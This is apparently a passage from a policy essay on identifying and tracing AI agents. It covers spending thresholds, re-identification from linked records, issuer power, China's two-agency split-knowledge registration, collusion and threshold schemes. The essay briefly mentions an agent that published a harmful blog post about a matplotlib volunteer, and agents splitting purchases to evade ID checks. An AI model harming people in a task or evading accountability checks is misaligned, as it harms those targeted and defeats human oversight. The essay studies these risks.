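A spending threshold is easy to get around, however. If agents need ID only for purchases above $500, one agent could make 1,000 purchases of $20 and spend $20,000 without showing ID. A shop can add these up only if it knows that the same agent made them, so even the lowest level of checking needs a stable identifier, though it does not have to contain a name. A spending threshold also doesn't cover harmful acts that involve no payment, such as the blog post that an agent published about the matplotlib volunteer.

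Strict payment rules might also push agents toward cryptocurrency, which has no built-in identity check and whose payments are hard to reverse. Hadfield and colleagues expect an agent that is shut out of banks to make this switch, and they suggest training models to refuse cryptocurrency transactions unless a person explicitly asks for them. An operator could still retrain a downloaded model to make these transactions without being asked.

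### What linked records reveal

A stable identifier creates the main privacy problem. Flanagan lists reasons someone might use an agent: a disability that makes websites hard to use, a search for affordable housing, a medical condition, or a new contract that current clients should not hear about. Each website receives only part of this information, but a shared identifier lets websites combine the parts.

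Suppose a million people use agents. One in 50 is looking for work in a certain field, one in 200 takes a certain medicine, and one in 5,000 wants a flat in a certain neighbourhood. A job site, a pharmacy and a housing site would each see someone who could be any of 20,000, 5,000 or 200 people. If the three facts are independent, the number of people who fit all of them by chance is

1,000,000 × 1/50 × 1/200 × 1/5,000 = 0.02.

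The combined record therefore almost certainly fits only one person, and a colleague or landlord might recognise them even though no site asked for a name.

A browsing history shows that someone looked at flights, whereas a delegation record may show their budget, conditions and which decisions they were willing to hand over. A seller that saw a $600 limit would know how much it could charge for a $400 seat.

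Chan and colleagues compare agent IDs to the cookies that advertisers use to track people across websites. They worry that companies could rank people by their agents' records and unfairly refuse service to some of them. A business could also learn what a long-running agent tends to choose and try to steer its choices.

### Who decides which agents may enter?

If agents need an ID to use important services, whoever issues the IDs can refuse or cancel them. A government could use this power against journalists or political opponents. The danger grows if the issuer must also certify that an agent is safe, because the issuer may then ask to see the agent's instructions and all the information the agent has about its owner.

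A few companies could gain similar power without any law. If most large websites relied on two or three networks to screen visitors, those networks' lists of approved agents would largely determine which agents could use the web. Websites may also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. Flanagan notes that an agent can compare prices and make a purchase without its owner seeing an advertisement.

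People who run their own agents have the most to lose from attribution requirements. Chan and colleagues warn that they could be locked out or forced to use a company's agent instead. They suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues certificates to anyone who can prove control of a website, including fraudsters, without checking who they are. A version for agents would keep the web open but would not connect an agent to a legal person. The rule that American pharmacies may buy only from authorised partners does identify a legal person, but it works by excluding everyone else.

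### Keeping the name in two halves

Some designs try to make agents traceable without telling businesses who owns them. Hadfield and colleagues describe one in which an independent registry gives the agent an identifier that works like a licence plate. A shop could ignore the identifier, check that it exists, or ask the registry for details such as what the agent may do. The owner's name could stay with a neutral third party until a legal process required its release. But if one organisation holds both the owners' names and the records linking them to agents, a thief or dishonest employee could take both.

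China's split-knowledge system, which He and colleagues described in July 2026, divides this information between two government agencies. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, knows who people are. The State Information Center (SIC), which belongs to the national planning agency, knows which agents belong together. For a user named Mei, registration works like this:

1. Mei opens SIC's app, which sends her to the ministry's identity service. The ministry checks her identity and her face, then tells SIC that she is a real person and gives it a reference number, say 7302. Any other organisation would get a different number for her.
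2. SIC gives Mei a digital identifier without learning her name.
3. Her agent creates a secret key and a public key. Mei registers the public key with SIC, which issues a signed credential linking it to her digital identifier.
4. When a service requires it, the agent uses the credential to produce a fresh proof for that request. The service checks the proof and keeps it.

China's internet registry, CNNIC, also gives the agent a public address formatted like an email address. The information is then spread out as follows.

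| Party | What its records show |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | 7302 is Mei |
| SIC | 7302 owns this agent and Mei's other registered agents |
| CNNIC | The agent's address and public key |
| A shop | An agent with this address, which belongs to some verified person, made a request at 10:04 |

If the agent defrauds the shop, the shop cannot look up the owner itself and has to take the proof to the police or a court. That authority orders SIC to hand over the agent's reference number, then orders the ministry to say whose number it is. Only the authority sees both answers. A thief would need both databases to identify an agent's owner, because SIC's contains no names and the ministry's contains nothing about agents.

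Law and procedure restrain the two agencies, but no technical control would block an improper order that both obeyed. Each can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently match the two logs to check whether the traces were justified. The system also does not notify Mei when someone identifies her.

### What happens if the holders collude

The protection depends on who shares records with whom.

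| Who pools their records | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| Two shops | What the agent did at both, because its address is the same everywhere |
| A shop and an airline | The same, and probably Mei's name, because her ticket carries it |
| SIC and an airline | Probably Mei's name and all her registered agents |
| SIC and the ministry | The names of everyone in the system who registered as an individual |

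He and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's actions can reveal its owner, and that SIC can link all of one person's agents. SIC could therefore bypass the ministry with help from any business that knows its customers' names. The paper's security analysis excludes collusion between a business and the tracing authority, and the paper treats collusion with SIC only as something the rules forbid.

A government that can give orders to both agencies can defeat the split. Having to issue two orders makes tracing one person slower and leaves a record in two places. But if the law allowed an order for the entire databases, a computer could match every reference number in minutes.

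A *threshold scheme* mathematically requires several parties to cooperate. In a toy version, the secret that unlocks Mei's name is 12. Three holders each receive one value of 12 + 5*x*, for *x* = 1, 2 and 3, reduced to its remainder after division by 31. Their shares are 17, 22 and 27. The first two holders can subtract 17 from 22 to get 5, then subtract 5 from 17 to recover the secret, 12. The holder of 17 alone learns nothing about the secret, because every number from 0 to 30 fits that share equally well.

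He and his colleagues concede that a threshold scheme would resist abuse better than theirs. They kept the two agencies because the ministry's service already worked that way, and a threshold scheme would have required rebuilding it. They also expect the state would appoint all the holders in practice. The scheme would help most if at least two of the three holders were independent of the government, but then legitimate traces would fail whenever both of them refused or lost their shares.

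The EU's digital identity wallet instead lets people hold their own credentials and choose what to disclose. This suits someone who fears the state more than companies, but it is weak for attribution, because an owner who has done something wrong can decline to disclose anything. He et al. also point out that the wallet's current formats show the same issuer signature every time someone uses a credential, so an issuer working with a website could recognise the user, although EU law forbids such tracking. They are comparing a rival with their own product, and He's company owns part of the joint venture that operates that product.

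### Does the split answer the objections?

The identity system only partly addresses tracking by businesses. A shop gets no name from it, but the agent's permanent address makes the agent easier to follow from site to site. Using a different address for each service would prevent this, but services could then no longer warn each other about an abusive agent by quoting its address.

A shop that blocks Mei's agent still cannot recognise the next one she registers. Only SIC can cut off all her agents, by cancelling their credentials so they fail the next check. SIC is supposed to do this only when an authorised government agency formally asks. He et al. say it is still undecided which agencies count as authorised and whether Mei could appeal.

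The split therefore does little to address the fear of state control. Registration is voluntary, but Mei will have little choice if most of the services she needs require proof of registration. People the face check fails to recognise cannot register. The paper itself gives the harshest reading of the design: "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". It argues that the design is defensible only where courts effectively restrain the authorities, and leaves open whether China meets that condition.

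The system also does not guarantee a precise trace. Sub-agents that share a connection to the system also share a key, so a trace leads to the whole group. A person can register any number of agents after one face check, which makes paying someone else to take the check more useful to a criminal. A customer with a wrong $2,900 ticket could not find the agent's owner on her own, and the authorities might not think her case justified two legal orders.

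He and his colleagues planned a public launch between July and September 2026 and promised to report how often anyone uses the tracing procedure. They don't appear to have published those figures yet. They also predict that countries with strong legal safeguards will refuse tracing requests from countries without them. An airline in a country without such safeguards could then verify that a foreign agent belongs to a real person but have no way to find out who.
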